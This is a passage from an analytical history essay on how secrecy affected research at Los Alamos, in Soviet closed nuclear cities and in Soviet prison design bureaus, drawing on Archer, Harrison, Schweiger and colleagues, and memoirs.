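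Condon was partly right about the other sites. John Manley, a physicist who had helped Oppenheimer plan the laboratory, later wrote to Groves that it needed someone to handle liaison with Oak Ridge. Manley could not divide a small supply of plutonium among the experiments that needed it without knowing when more would arrive and how much. He also could not say how much polonium to order without knowing how long it took to make compared with plutonium. Groves had barred the colloquium from discussing this kind of information. Manley added that he could not understand why Groves seemed to see a liaison officer as a competitor.

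### Three problems, then nine

Feynman's story about the computing group is the closest thing to a before-and-after test from the Manhattan Project. The group used IBM punched-card machines, designed for business accounting, to calculate how a bomb would behave. Many of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically skilled recruits. According to Archer, the detachment had the highest average score of any unit on the Army's general classification test.

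When Feynman took over, the group had finished three problems in nine months. Nobody had told the soldiers what their numbers meant. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave the soldiers a lecture on what they were calculating and why. By his account, they then worked at night without supervision, invented better procedures, and finished nine problems in three months.

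Output rose ninefold, from three problems in nine months (a third of a problem per month) to nine in three months (three per month). Feynman put the increase at "nearly ten times."

Archer's count supports the later figure of three problems per month. He finds 12 between April and July 1945. For the earlier period he says only that the group finished fewer than one per month. Other accounts imply a smaller improvement. Feynman recalls a colleague telling him shortly before the bomb test that the group was completing nearly two problems a month, which would be almost six times the original rate. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a little over a fourfold gain.

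Whichever ratio is right, the lecture cannot have caused the whole speed-up, because the group also changed how it worked. Each problem was a deck of cards that operators carried from machine to machine, adding at one and multiplying at the next. With a single deck in circulation, much of the equipment stood idle. The group began circulating decks of different colors so it could work on up to three problems at once. Archer attributes a major part of the speed-up to this change. At best, it would have tripled output without any single problem finishing sooner. If it did triple output, a ninefold improvement would leave a factor of three for everything else.

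Better management was probably part of that remainder. Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system, had stopped supervising it and was amusing himself by making a machine print tables of arctangents, so Feynman replaced him in January 1945. Some of the gain also came from longer hours. The group had been using faster multiplying machines since November 1944, and its operators, who had all started without experience, had been practicing for months.

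The lecture still deserves some credit for the gain from the colored cards. Archer describes the new method as one of the improvements the operators found after they learned what the work was for. People who thought they were punching meaningless numbers might never have looked for it.

The date of the lecture could help separate these causes. If output stayed low for months after Feynman arrived and jumped as soon as he gave the lecture, a new manager and new machines would be poor explanations for the jump. Archer gives April 1945 as the lecture's probable date, apparently because the group finished nothing in March and a great deal afterwards. If he inferred the date from the speed-up, the date is not evidence that the lecture caused it. Feynman's story may be too tidy in other ways as well. Lewis's *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a critical review of the laboratory's wartime computing,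 identifies bias in the more commonly used sources, and Feynman's account is surely one of the most popular.

Telling the operators the purpose of the work probably sped it up. It may have doubled or tripled the pace, but these accounts don't justify crediting it with the whole ninefold gain.

Once the operators knew what the numbers meant, they could tell that a higher pressure implied a more powerful explosion. Shortly before the first bomb test, the laboratory needed a particular calculation within about a month, which Feynman at first said was impossible. His group dropped everything else to work on it. When the operators found a mistake, they noticed that it had corrupted only the nearby cards and was spreading gradually through the deck of about fifty. Instead of starting again, they reran just ten cards around the error, which was faster, then merged the corrected cards back into the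 main deck and finished in time. Somebody who knew nothing about bombs could have invented this method, but would have had less reason to try.

The operators had a more basic problem than Szilard did, because they didn't know what their work was for. One lecture fixed this, but even at Los Alamos the director had to ask permission for it.

### The switch to implosion

In the summer of 1944 the laboratory had to abandon its main design for a plutonium bomb, which worked like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. The first plutonium from a reactor in Tennessee contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope whose atoms often split on their own and release neutrons. Those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would lose most of its explosive force. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surround the plutonium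 and squeeze it inward from all sides. Hawkins called it the only hope and, on the evidence then available, "a not very good one".

Implosion needed nuclear physicists, explosives experts and theorists at the same time. In August Oppenheimer took the work away from the Ordnance Division and split it between two new divisions. Bacher ran one, which studied how the core would collapse and specified its parts. The chemist George Kistiakowsky ran the other, which developed the explosives. In memos that Los Alamos National Laboratory reprinted, Oppenheimer told Bacher to help with instruments for Kistiakowsky's work, and Kistiakowsky to supply explosive charges for Bacher's experiments. Both had to keep William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of ordnance, "promptly and fully informed".

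Some important suggestions came from people outside the groups responsible. The mathematician John von Neumann first visited in September 1943 and became a consultant. Archer says von Neumann pressed the laboratory to pursue implosion and to use its IBM machines for implosion calculations, although it had decided to order them for the gun design. He could hardly have given this advice if he had heard only about his own narrow task. Rudolf Peierls, who came with the British scientists, suggested adapting a British method for calculating blast waves.

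However, none of these sources credits a particular advance in implosion to the colloquium. Kaiser and Diven praise open discussion in general. The wartime documents describe managers coordinating the work through divisions, memos and committees, which a more compartmentalized laboratory could also have set up. The job of the "Cowpuncher" Committee, for example, was to "ride herd on" the implosion program.

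Openness probably made that coordination much quicker, because Oppenheimer could reassign scientists who already knew what the bomb was and why the gun design had failed. When Parsons asked for more authority that September, Oppenheimer replied that he would support Parsons's decisions only after competent technical discussion in which everyone vitally concerned had been heard. This policy would have made little sense if the laboratory's members could not know about each other's work. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, eleven months after the reorganization.

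### The spies inside the fence

Groves had good reason to worry about how much people at Los Alamos knew. At least three of them gave the Soviet Union information about the implosion bomb, which Soviet designers later copied.

Klaus Fuchs arrived with the British scientists in 1944 and worked on implosion calculations in the theoretical division. He could learn how the whole bomb worked, including its materials and dimensions, and he passed on a detailed description. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 18 when he arrived, worked on implosion experiments and told Soviet agents about the method. David Greenglass, an Army machinist whose shop made equipment for the explosives work, supplied rough sketches of molds for explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward.

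Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Fuchs was "by far the most grave" of the known leaks (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). The public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s, so Oppenheimer's ranking covers only the cases known at the time.

In general, the men with more access leaked more serious information, which supports the basic case for compartmentalization. But restricting access inside the laboratory would not have kept the implosion design from Fuchs, because his job was to calculate implosions. Hall also needed to understand implosion for his experiments. Restrictions might have kept Fuchs from learning about work outside his field. Greenglass passed on information even though he had little access to the science.

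Neither the fence nor the censorship of letters could stop a trusted employee from driving out with secrets. When Feynman's wife was dying, he borrowed a car from his friend Fuchs to reach her in Albuquerque. He learned only later that Fuchs had used the same car to take secrets to Santa Fe. Fuchs spied even though he understood the need for secrecy, so Oppenheimer's argument that informed people would be more careful did not hold for him, though it may have held for most of the staff.

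Los Alamos still went from a half-built site to two usable bombs in about 28 months, which suggests that isolation alone does not cripple research, though it may have slowed the work. The clearest complaints about lost work concerned the remaining limits on sharing information, such as those between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge and those on the computing staff, more than the remote location. A government with enough money and a remote site could copy this arrangement and avoid much of the delay that compartmentalization causes. It would then have to trust hundreds of people with most of the secret, and at least two of the people trusted with it at Los Alamos gave it away.

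## Soviet closed nuclear cities

In 1946 the Soviet Union set up its counterpart to Los Alamos at Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometers east of Moscow. Officials took Sarov off public maps and called it Arzamas-16, after a real town to the north. Physicists there, under scientific director Yuli Khariton, designed the first Soviet atomic bomb, which exploded in a test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

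Like Los Alamos, Arzamas-16 was isolated and generously funded, but the Soviet state treated most of its business as secret and used prisoners to build its laboratories. These differences make the speed of the Soviet program hard to interpret. Soviet officials kept careful records of their secrets, which the economic historian Mark Harrison has used to study what secrecy cost.

### Life in a closed city

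*The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) describes the rules of Soviet closed cities. Visitors needed explicit permission and had to pass checkpoints, and foreigners could not enter. Anyone who wanted to move there needed clearance from the security police, later called the KGB. Residents had to keep secret where they lived. Some of the nuclear and missile towns were deep in the Urals and Siberia, out of reach of enemy bombers, and appeared only on classified maps.

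In return, the government tried to give its research towns better apartments, better-stocked shops and more cultural life than other places. These privileges must have helped it recruit for jobs it could not advertise, although it could also move scientists where it wanted them.

Planners wanted forest to hide a town from spies, but nuclear work also needed large amounts of water, and some towns needed a railroad nearby. When the government added a second weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, officials chose the site partly because another closed city, Ozyorsk, could supply it. They wanted the new laboratory to compete with the original one at Sarov and to carry on if an attack destroyed it. Some of the duplicated work in the Soviet program was therefore deliberate, so not all of it can be blamed on compartmentalization.

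The limits on what scientists could learn from other sites followed a rule in a 1927 Communist Party resolution, quoted in Harrison's *Accounting for Secrets* (2013), that secret matters should go "only to those for whom it is absolutely necessary to be informed." Every Soviet agency and enterprise had a "first department" that held its classified papers under security police supervision. A physicist who wanted a report from another site needed the right clearance, and the first department then had to log the report, track it and lock it in a safe after work.

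Scientists inside the fence could talk to each other more easily. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was at Arzamas-16 from 1950 to 1968, worked closely there with Yakov Zeldovich, who led another group of theorists. In this respect, the Soviet laboratory was probably much like Los Alamos.

Clearances could also keep able people out. Harrison and Zaksauskienė suggest in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* that the KGB's control over hiring may have selected against talent. In Soviet Lithuania, officials turned down about 7 percent of clearance applications in both 1973 and 1981, sometimes because of an applicant's family. The bomb program could evidently make exceptions. Khariton ran the most secret laboratory in the country even though his mother had emigrated and the Soviet government had expelled his father.

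Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990) describes columns of prisoners walking past his windows in the mornings on their way to build the town. Prisoners who had finished their sentences knew where the laboratory was, so the authorities sent them into permanent exile in Magadan, in the far east, and other remote places. This way of keeping the secret greatly harmed the prisoners but did not delay the program. A government unwilling to treat its builders this way would have needed a slower or riskier way to hide the location.

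### What the 1949 test shows

According to *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, the first American bombs came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the first Soviet test came four years after that. The Soviet program also took roughly four years once it had full support, because the bomb became the country's first priority only after the American attacks on Japan. Groves's organization had taken a little under three years.

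The war had wrecked the Soviet Union, but its bomb project had a large head start. *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that in October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who directed the project, received a detailed plan of the American plutonium implosion bomb. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was essentially a copy. Soviet leaders also knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which American officials had taken until 1941 to accept.

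Participants have disagreed about how much the stolen plan mattered. In 1993 Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that intelligence officers, rather than physicists, were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* reports a lecture in which they pointed to Soviet nuclear research from before 1941. Khariton was defending his life's work, and the former intelligence officers on the other side also had reputations to protect. The best evidence for the physicists is the bomb they tested in 1951, which they designed themselves and which was lighter and much more powerful than the copy. It shows that they could design a bomb without American help, but not that they would have had one ready by 1949.

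The Soviet designers had a stolen bomb plan, but they still needed plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor, at what is now Ozyorsk, started up in June 1948, only 14 months before the first bomb test. If the designers at Arzamas-16 had to wait for plutonium, the stolen plan saved less time than it seems to have, and the barriers between sites may also have caused less delay, as in Groves's project.

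The effort was also exceptionally large. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a state-owned economy in which leaders could concentrate people, materials and money on one goal, and hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories took part. The 1949 test therefore shows that a heavily compartmentalized program can succeed, but it is poor evidence of how much concealment slowed the work. An open Soviet program with the same plan, priority and labor might have finished in three years, or it might have had to wait just as long for plutonium.

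The rest of Soviet industry provides a rough comparison. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study of why the country had so much trouble with new technology, Gustafson (1981) found that high-priority sectors, notably the military ones, had strong technical skills and learned well from foreign technology. Neglected industries learned poorly even when they imported it. Military work was presumably at least as secret as civilian work, so secrecy is unlikely to explain why the civilian industries did worse. Priority is a better explanation, but Gustafson thought that concentrating scarce resources on a few projects could not raise productivity across the economy and was by then no longer enough even for the military.

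### Who could read the stolen papers

Very few Soviet scientists knew about the American material. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, read the intelligence reports and assigned research without saying where his ideas came from. Some groups must have worked hard to find answers he already had.

Whether this was a waste depends on what Kurchatov would have done otherwise. Suppose a spy reports a value for how readily plutonium absorbs neutrons, and a laboratory that knows nothing of the report spends four months measuring it. The spy might have copied the number wrongly, or the Americans might have planted it. If the laboratory's result agrees with it, Kurchatov has lost four months of the laboratory's time, but he can now trust the number. The blind measurement is a better check because staff who had seen the spy's number first might have stopped looking for errors as soon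 as their own result came close.

Kurchatov would surely have ordered measurements of the most important quantities anyway, since a failed test could have led to his death, so keeping the source secret added little delay there. Secrecy would have wasted more effort on smaller matters, where a hint could have saved an engineer from testing four materials the Americans had already ruled out. To know how common this was, a historian would have to compare, item by item, what Kurchatov read with what he then asked people to do.

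The Soviet hydrogen bomb program may be an example of a useful check. In 1948 Sakharov joined a Moscow group assigned to verify the hydrogen bomb calculations of Zeldovich's group. Within months he proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953. Zeldovich's design resembled an early American one that turned out not to work. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* that he had come to believe the main idea behind Zeldovich's design came from espionage, although he couldn't prove it and had not suspected it at the time.

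If Sakharov was right about the origin of the idea, not knowing about the American design may have helped him. A young physicist who knew that the Americans were working on a design might have hesitated to replace it. But secrecy did not prevent wasted effort, because Zeldovich's group kept working on the older design for years. Sakharov was also an extraordinary physicist, and might have looked for something better even if he had known about the American work.

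### A third of the files

Harrison's two studies of Soviet records measure the extra work of doing business in secret. *Accounting for Secrets* describes how officials tracked a classified document from typing to burning. The typist recorded how many copies she had made and where each one went. The sender and the recipient both entered the document in a ledger. Important offices counted their secret papers every month, and at least two officials had to sign the count. When a new person took over an office, the old and new occupants signed a list of everything in it. Officials also had to sign a record when they burned a document.

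Harrison compares this to a turnover tax, because every transfer of a secret document took up officials' working time. The work also multiplied, because ledgers and inventories were themselves secret and officials had to track them in further inventories. When one section of the Lithuanian KGB changed hands in June 1965, its files held about 1,400 pages of documents, and its ledgers of incoming and outgoing mail came to 2,600 pages.

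To measure the burden, Harrison used the catalog of Lithuanian KGB records at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The catalog describes every file, which is rare for Soviet archives. He set aside 1,880 files on individual cases and sorted the other 3,433, which concerned management, by keywords in their descriptions. Of the 1,003 management files from 1954 to 1982, 34 percent dealt with handling secret papers. The commonly cited figure of one third is accurate as a share of the surviving management files, but it does not measure the office's time or money.

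The difference matters because the share depends heavily on which records officials happened to keep. It was 8 percent from 1940 to 1953, when the security police were busy fighting armed resistance to Soviet rule. From 1983 to 1991 it was 71 percent, mainly because 249 ledgers from 1984 and 1985 survived. Harrison suspects that officials normally burned ledgers after a few years. If so, 34 percent understates the burden in ordinary times, though it might not if they burned just as many routine reports.

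The comparable figures Harrison found elsewhere were much smaller. London's Metropolitan Police spent about 5 percent of its budget on general and checking paperwork in the mid-2000s. In 2010 the three American departments that classify the most documents spent the equivalent of about 3 percent of their personnel costs on protecting classified information. He grants that neither comparison is fully satisfactory. Both figures are shares of spending, while his is a share of files, and a file of inventories may take far less work than a file of surveillance reports.

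He also does not apply the figure to the whole Soviet state, which would require other agencies to be about as secretive as the KGB, different kinds of work to produce similar amounts of paper, and archivists to have kept a representative selection. Research institutes fit the second condition especially badly, because physicists spend much of their time on experiments and calculations, while paper was a large part of what the KGB produced. The KGB's Lithuanian office sent or received 1.3 million secret items in 1973, or about four per employee each working day.

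Suppose a physicist at Arzamas-16 spent a tenth of her time on paperwork, and a third of that on accounting for secrets. She would lose about 3 percent of her working time, or a week and a half each year, which would not delay a bomb by much. The more serious losses would come from useful reports she didn't know existed, and those losses would not appear in any records.

### Camps that could not give their address

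The other study, *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2012), shows how secrecy interfered with practical work. It traces the problem to two biologists, Nina Klyueva and Grigorii Roskin, who had shared early results on a possible cancer drug with American specialists. Officials denounced them at hundreds of closed meetings in 1947, and a new law that June punished even the careless disclosure or loss of state secrets. The detailed instructions that followed ran to 47 printed pages and were themselves top secret, so officials with only an ordinary "secret" clearance could not read their new obligations.

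The Gulag, which ran the labor camps, put the location of its camps first on its new list of secrets. But the camps still had to buy food and fuel. In February 1949 an official in Moldavia reported that the local fuel distributor was returning the camps' orders. Each order was secret because it included a camp's delivery address, and the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units. Orders for meat and grain had the same problem.

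New rules also disrupted payments. They required camps to identify themselves by mailbox number, but the state bank held the camps' accounts under their real names and refused transfers that did not match. The camps could not legally give the bank those names, even though it already had them.

Officials proposed disguising the camps as military units. Finance officials in the ministry pointed out that military units could not have overdrafts, and the camps relied on 10.6 billion rubles of bank credit. Another official added that everyone knew the state bank did not fund military units, so the disguise would give the camps away. The ministry didn't settle the matter until February 1953, four years after the complaint from Moldavia.

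The new rules did not starve the camps or shut them down. Harrison infers that a full breakdown was more a threat than a reality, because officials worked around the rules. For example, the department that handled supplies kept giving the bank the camps' real names and asked permission to send the names by secret courier. His account comes mostly from a single file, which is enough to show that the new rules caused the trouble but not to measure it.

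Harrison uses a simple model to explain why a ruler might accept such costs. The ruler keeps what the economy could produce, minus what people divert into unauthorized dealings, minus the cost of carrying out authorized business:

net output = potential output − diverted output − transaction costs

More secrecy reduces the diverted output but raises transaction costs. The best level for the ruler is the point at which a little more secrecy would raise transaction costs by as much as it reduced the losses from diversion. The Gulag file shows transaction costs rising after the rules tightened, but it contains no evidence on how much diversion the rules prevented, so it cannot show whether Stalin had gone past the best level. In his later review, *Secrecy and State Capacity*, Harrison concludes that secrecy helped Soviet leaders act decisively but weakened their ability to direct the state.

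The file also suggests that the bomb program suffered less from this problem than ordinary camps did. A separate administration ran the camps that built atomic plants. By July 1949 the railways were already handling its shipments by mailbox number, under an arrangement known only to the necessary officials and stationmasters. The official who objected to the military disguise recommended a similar system, already in use in the defense industry. Secrecy caused the worst trouble when a new rule took effect before anyone had worked out how to follow it. A covert program could avoid much of this by arranging its false names, bank accounts and delivery points in advance, at least for routine supplies. Unusual equipment would be harder to buy secretly, because a supplier may need to know what the buyer wants it for.

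### What happened to the science cities

Schweiger and colleagues studied whether Soviet investment in a wider group of research towns had lasting effects. They identified 95 "science cities" in present-day Russia, which the Soviet government had created or developed around research laboratories, most of them military. After the Soviet Union collapsed, government research spending fell by about 75 percent as a share of the economy, and half of the country's researchers lost their jobs.

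The economists matched 79 municipalities that contained a science city with 61 that did not, reusing some of the 61. They chose pairs that had been similar in the years after the Second World War, in traits such as population growth, climate, nearby defense factories and distance from a railroad. The government did not place science cities at random, but the economists argue that its reasons had little to do with which towns would prosper decades later.

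In 2010, the share of residents with a university degree was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the science cities than in the matched towns. Research and computing jobs made up about 2.4 percentage points more of employment and paid about 4,400 rubles a month more. From 2006 to 2015, inventors in each science city accounted for about eight more European patent applications on average, counting a shared patent as a fraction for each inventor. Fourteen of the science cities now receive government support again, and leaving them out reduces the difference in patent applications by about 65 percent. The economists' CEPR summary, *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, says most of the other results barely change, although the difference in the share of research and computing jobs also shrinks substantially. The published article, *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*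 (2022), attributes the lasting advantage to skilled people who stayed and to the benefits of having many of them in one place.

These results do not prove that secrecy did no harm to Soviet research. Only about a fifth of the science-city municipalities in the data were closed, and the economists matched those with other closed towns, such as military bases that did no research. Any effect of closure shared by both towns in a pair cancels out. Five closed science cities had no suitable match and were dropped from the comparison. The wage and employment results also leave out closed cities, because the Russian statistical office generally publishes no such data for them.

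The towns in each pair differ mainly in that only one received laboratories and scientists. The study therefore measures how concentrated investment in research affected a town decades later, not what its researchers lost because of secrecy.

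## Soviet prison design bureaus

The prisoners who built Arzamas-16 were laborers, but the Soviet security police also imprisoned engineers and scientists and put them to work in their own fields, under guard, in secret laboratories and design offices called sharashkas. The first opened around 1930, and the system ended in 1953. Most sharashkas worked on weapons, including aircraft, naval guns and gunpowder.

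Some of the best-known Soviet aircraft of the Second World War came from sharashkas, which were prisons as well as secret workplaces. Their success can suggest that good engineers will produce results under almost any conditions, but coercion affects research in ways unrelated to secrecy.

### Daily life and rewards

Under a 1930 government order, engineers convicted of sabotage were to get the literature, materials and instruments their work required. At least one bureau, in Kazan, was well equipped, with its own test station and machine shop inside an aircraft-engine factory.

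Nuriev's *Labour equivalent to a feat* reconstructs life at the Kazan bureau from archives and prisoners' memoirs. Like other sharashkas, the bureau answered to two authorities. An industrial ministry set its technical tasks, while the security police, then called the NKVD, guarded the prisoners and appointed the bureau's head. These heads were officers with some technical education but often understood little of what the prisoners were doing.

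Free employees did the junior technical jobs so the prisoners could spend their time on skilled work. The free employees signed a promise to talk to prisoners only about work. They could know a prisoner's first name and patronymic but could not ask for his surname. These rules isolated the prisoners without compartmentalizing the engineering, because a technician could still tell a designer that a part had cracked.

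Conditions in the bureaus were much better than in ordinary labor camps. According to HistoryNet's review of the memoirs of Leonid Kerber, an aircraft radio engineer, the designers held with him were not starved or physically tortured, but worked under constant threat of reprisal. Many had already been in ordinary camps. Vasily Lapshin, a metalworking engineer at Kazan, had been in one at Kotlas in the north, and Kerber came from one in the Arkhangelsk region.

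The greatest reward was freedom. According to the Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, the authorities released Kerber in May 1941, about three years into an eight-year sentence, and he kept working at the same bureau as a civilian. But good work did not guarantee release. In June 1945 the director of the Kazan factory was still asking the authorities to free seven specialists who had improved one of its engines. Nuriev found no reply but assumes they went free.

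### Tupolev and Petlyakov at TsKB-29

Andrei Tupolev was one of the world's most successful aircraft designers before his arrest. Russian Life's *andrey tupolev* credits his planes with 78 world records. The police arrested him along with colleagues from the country's main aviation institute. Estes's *Today in Aviation History* dates his arrest to 21 October 1937.

*Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (Kinville, 2016) describes how Tupolev spent about a year in a Moscow prison before the police moved him to TsKB-29, a new design bureau in a camp at Bolshevo, northeast of the city. Barbed wire and miles of forest surrounded the camp, which had a barracks, a kitchen and a building with desks and drawing boards. The police split the prisoners into four teams, each with a different aircraft to design. Dividing engineers by project is normal, and nothing in Kinville's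 account suggests that the teams had to hide their work from one another.

Vladimir Petlyakov's team began with a twin-engine high-altitude fighter, which first flew in December 1939. The government then wanted a dive bomber instead, so the team converted the design into the Pe-2, which was in production by the end of 1940. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. HistoryNet credits the Pe-2 to a group of 150 specialists under Tupolev, perhaps because he was the most senior designer in the prison. Kinville's account, which describes separate teams, is more specific.

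The police first wanted Tupolev's own team to design a four-engine dive bomber that could fly at 10,000 meters and dive steeply at 900 kilometers per hour. By April 1939 the team had 24 members, who unanimously judged such an aircraft virtually impossible to build and proposed one with two engines. That autumn, after seeing what German dive bombers did in Poland in September, the government ordered a fast twin-engine aircraft much closer to what the prisoners had wanted. The prototype of the bomber, later named the Tu-2, flew on 29 January 1941.

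The 15 months from order to first flight leave out earlier work, since the team had already started thinking about a twin-engine dive bomber. Counting from April 1939, it took 21 months. The aircraft was also far from ready when it first flew. It officially entered service in March 1942, but it proved too complicated for conditions at the front and went through further changes. It did not reach the front in large numbers until June 1944, more than four and a half years after the order.

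Comparing the Tu-2's development time with those of aircraft from free bureaus cannot show whether prison slowed the work, because the aircraft differ too much. A single-engine fighter takes less work than a twin-engine bomber, and adapting an old airframe is easier than designing a new one.

The project's progress after Tupolev's release in the summer of 1941 is weak evidence of whether the engineers worked better once they were free. Many of the same engineers continued the project as free men, but Germany had just invaded and the government was moving the aircraft industry east. That upheaval caused much of the delay after 1941.

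### Engines and rockets at Kazan

The Kazan bureau, OKB-16, worked on ordinary piston engines and experimental rockets. It grew out of a project that the security police had begun in May 1939 to build a powerful aircraft engine by joining two existing ones. In August 1940 the designers moved to a Kazan factory to build and test the engine. Another prison bureau moved to the same site during the wartime evacuation in autumn 1941. Nuriev estimates from prisoners' recollections that 25 to 35 imprisoned specialists worked there over the years, with 20 to 25 free employees.

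Alexei Charomsky, who led the evacuated bureau, had been imprisoned because an aircraft diesel engine he designed developed faults in production. The factory blamed the design, and the institute behind the design blamed the factory. The police arrested Charomsky and several assistants, then decided the air force needed the engine urgently and made him chief designer of a prison bureau to fix it. The bureau built and tested two diesels between 1939 and 1941, solving a problem Charomsky could have kept working on in his old job.

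Other prisoners at Kazan improved the VK-105PF, a piston engine for fighters and bombers. They changed the ignition and injected water so that the engine could run on lower-octane fuel. The changes made two types of aircraft 30 to 40 kilometers per hour faster in flight tests. The task was well defined because the engine already existed and a test could show whether a change had helped.

The rocket work was more ambitious. Valentin Glushko, later a leading designer of Soviet space rockets, was sent to Kazan in 1940 to develop liquid-fuel rocket engines. In January 1943 Sergei Korolev, the future head of the Soviet space program, took charge of a group that fitted one of these engines to a Pe-2 to increase its speed. Workers began assembling the equipment in February, and flight tests took place that summer.

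A decree granted Glushko early release on 27 July 1944. A month later, an accident on the ground exposed a weakness in the engine's electrical ignition, and the bureau switched to a fuel mixture that ignited by itself. Glushko's team therefore solved one of its most important problems after he won his release. Tests remained dangerous, and boosters exploded in flight more than once. One experimental fighter reached 805 kilometers per hour with a booster running.

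In *The Market for Inventions*, a study of Soviet research on new aircraft engines, Mark Harrison concludes that rockets, jets and steam turbines contributed nothing practical to the Soviet war effort, unlike improvements to ordinary piston engines. The rockets failed because they burned fuel too quickly to power aircraft well, not because their designers were prisoners.

### Why the aircraft don't show that prison worked

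Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* calls the prison bureaus a stunning success and cites an NKVD report of 20 projects, 12 of which reached mass production. That record is impressive if accurate, but the NKVD was reporting on its own prisons. It also chose designers with proven talent and gave them projects the military wanted to put into production. A free bureau with those advantages might have done as well or better.

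The count also leaves out aircraft that people might have designed if the state had not arrested them. The state had taken the designers in its prison bureaus from working ones. Tupolev lost about a year in an ordinary prison, and his team then spent months on a specification it considered hopeless. Kinville notes that the police accused dozens of other prominent people in the aircraft industry and that the state executed many of them.

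The damage to rocketry is easier to see. Glushko and Korolev had worked together on a rocket aircraft in 1936 and 1937. According to Harrison, their arrests and those of other designers caused "a complete break in rocket research". Korolev got his group at Kazan about five years after that first project, so some of the success there came from resuming work that the state had stopped.

The war also made the government need bombers badly enough to give prisoners engines, factory space and test pilots, and to accept aircraft it might have rejected in peacetime. The war gave many prisoners a reason to work hard, whatever they thought of their guards.

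### Secrecy, coercion and bad information

Harrison's studies help separate the effects of secrecy from those of coercion and staff selection, because most of the designers he follows were free. Military research was secret in both free and prison bureaus, so secrecy alone cannot explain a difference between them. Coercion or the way the police picked staff for the prison bureaus might explain it.

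Harrison's records cover about 30 major projects for new kinds of aircraft propulsion between 1932 and 1946: ten for steam turbines, 13 for jet engines and seven for rockets. The designers worked in isolation from similar projects abroad, but often lagged only narrowly behind them. In 1937 Soviet officials had a fairly complete and mostly correct list of foreign steam projects, though it lacked technical detail. The designers could evidently do competent research despite secrecy and isolation, although Harrison cannot say how far they would have got with full access to foreign work.

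Other countries also kept their jet research secret. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004) mentions that the American National Academy of Sciences declared the turbojet technically infeasible in June 1940. A German turbojet aircraft had flown in secret the year before. Secrecy misled outsiders in this case, but it did not stop the Germans from building the aircraft.

A more serious problem for the Soviet program was that the officials who paid for research knew less about it than the designers did. Each designer was sure, or acted sure, that his own approach was right, and it could take years to find out whether it was. Harrison explains how this could drive good people away. Suppose a talented engineer can earn 1,200 rubles a month elsewhere and a weak one 600, and a research office that cannot tell them apart pays everyone 900. The weak engineer will want to stay, and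 the talented one will be tempted to leave.

A prison bureau avoided part of this problem in a brutal way. Tupolev could not leave for a better salary, and his record before his arrest had already shown what he could do. But imprisoning good designers did not help officials decide what to ask them to design, as the four-engine dive bomber shows.

Secrecy can make bad information worse. In *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, Harrison (2003) studies the attempt to power aircraft with steam turbines, which the government abandoned in 1939. He lists military secrecy among several conditions that encouraged designers to seek money for their own benefit, along with loose budgets, uncertainty about when research would produce results, and the designers' better knowledge of their own projects. He does not say how much of the waste each condition caused. Some of the spending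 was not really waste, because nobody could know in 1932 that steam was a dead end, and engineers in Britain, France, Germany and the United States tried it too.

Free designers also faced political danger. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had run the Red Army's equipment purchases and was enthusiastic about rockets, was executed in 1937. Charomsky was arrested for a technical failure of the kind that experimental work regularly produces. Designers who saw this had good reason to avoid risky ideas, or at least to make sure someone else would get the blame. That fear could slow research in an open program as easily as in a secret one.

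### What the prisoners said

Prisoners' accounts suggest that many wanted to do the work. Lateral Magazine says the choice was often obvious for the experts, and quotes one prisoner on the food, the warmth and the work. Nuriev describes inventions as a "ticket out" for the staff at Kazan, because solving an assigned problem gave them hope of release. By comparison, free specialists at a rocket institute earned about two and a half times the average industrial wage in 1941.

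It is much harder to know whether prisoners held back effort or ideas. The memoirs Nuriev quotes describe arrests, transfers and engineering tasks but not deliberate slacking, though it may still have happened. Kerber was convicted partly of sabotage, and a prisoner with that record could hardly admit to working slowly. Memoirs written later may also leave it out. According to HistoryNet, censors heavily cut Kerber's 1973 manuscript before it was first published, and a man who had spent years on a famous bomber might not want to recall doing as little as possible.

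Withheld ideas would be even harder to detect than slow work, because a guard can see that an engineer is away from his desk but not that he is keeping a better wing design to himself. The clearest evidence against such withholding is that the Tupolev team told the police that their four-engine bomber would not work. Keeping quiet might have been safer in the short run, though the prisoners would later have had to answer for the aircraft.

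### Finished designs and open questions

Captive experts can complete well-defined engineering tasks, at least when they arrive with the necessary skills and have equipment to work with. The Pe-2, the Tu-2 and the improved piston engine support this. These projects are weaker evidence about exploratory research, where nobody yet knows which approach will work or even which question to ask.

Harrison's 2004 study gives a reason to expect prison bureaus to do worse in the early stage of research than in the later stage, when the customer can write down what he wants. He argues that early work on new engines "could not be regimented from above" because officials did not know enough to give the right orders. Instead, they let rival designers propose projects and compete for money. The government went back to directing the research itself only between 1944 and 1946, once it was clear that jet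 engines worked.

The rocket engines built at Kazan are a partial exception. Valentin Kravchenko, the NKVD official in charge of the prison bureaus, praised Glushko's group for original solutions to problems where no working design existed to copy. Kravchenko had an interest in praising the bureaus he ran, but the group did build engines that flew. However, Glushko and Korolev had formed their main ideas about rocket aircraft before their arrests, so the case shows only that prisoners could develop a new technology, and they might not have thought of it in prison.

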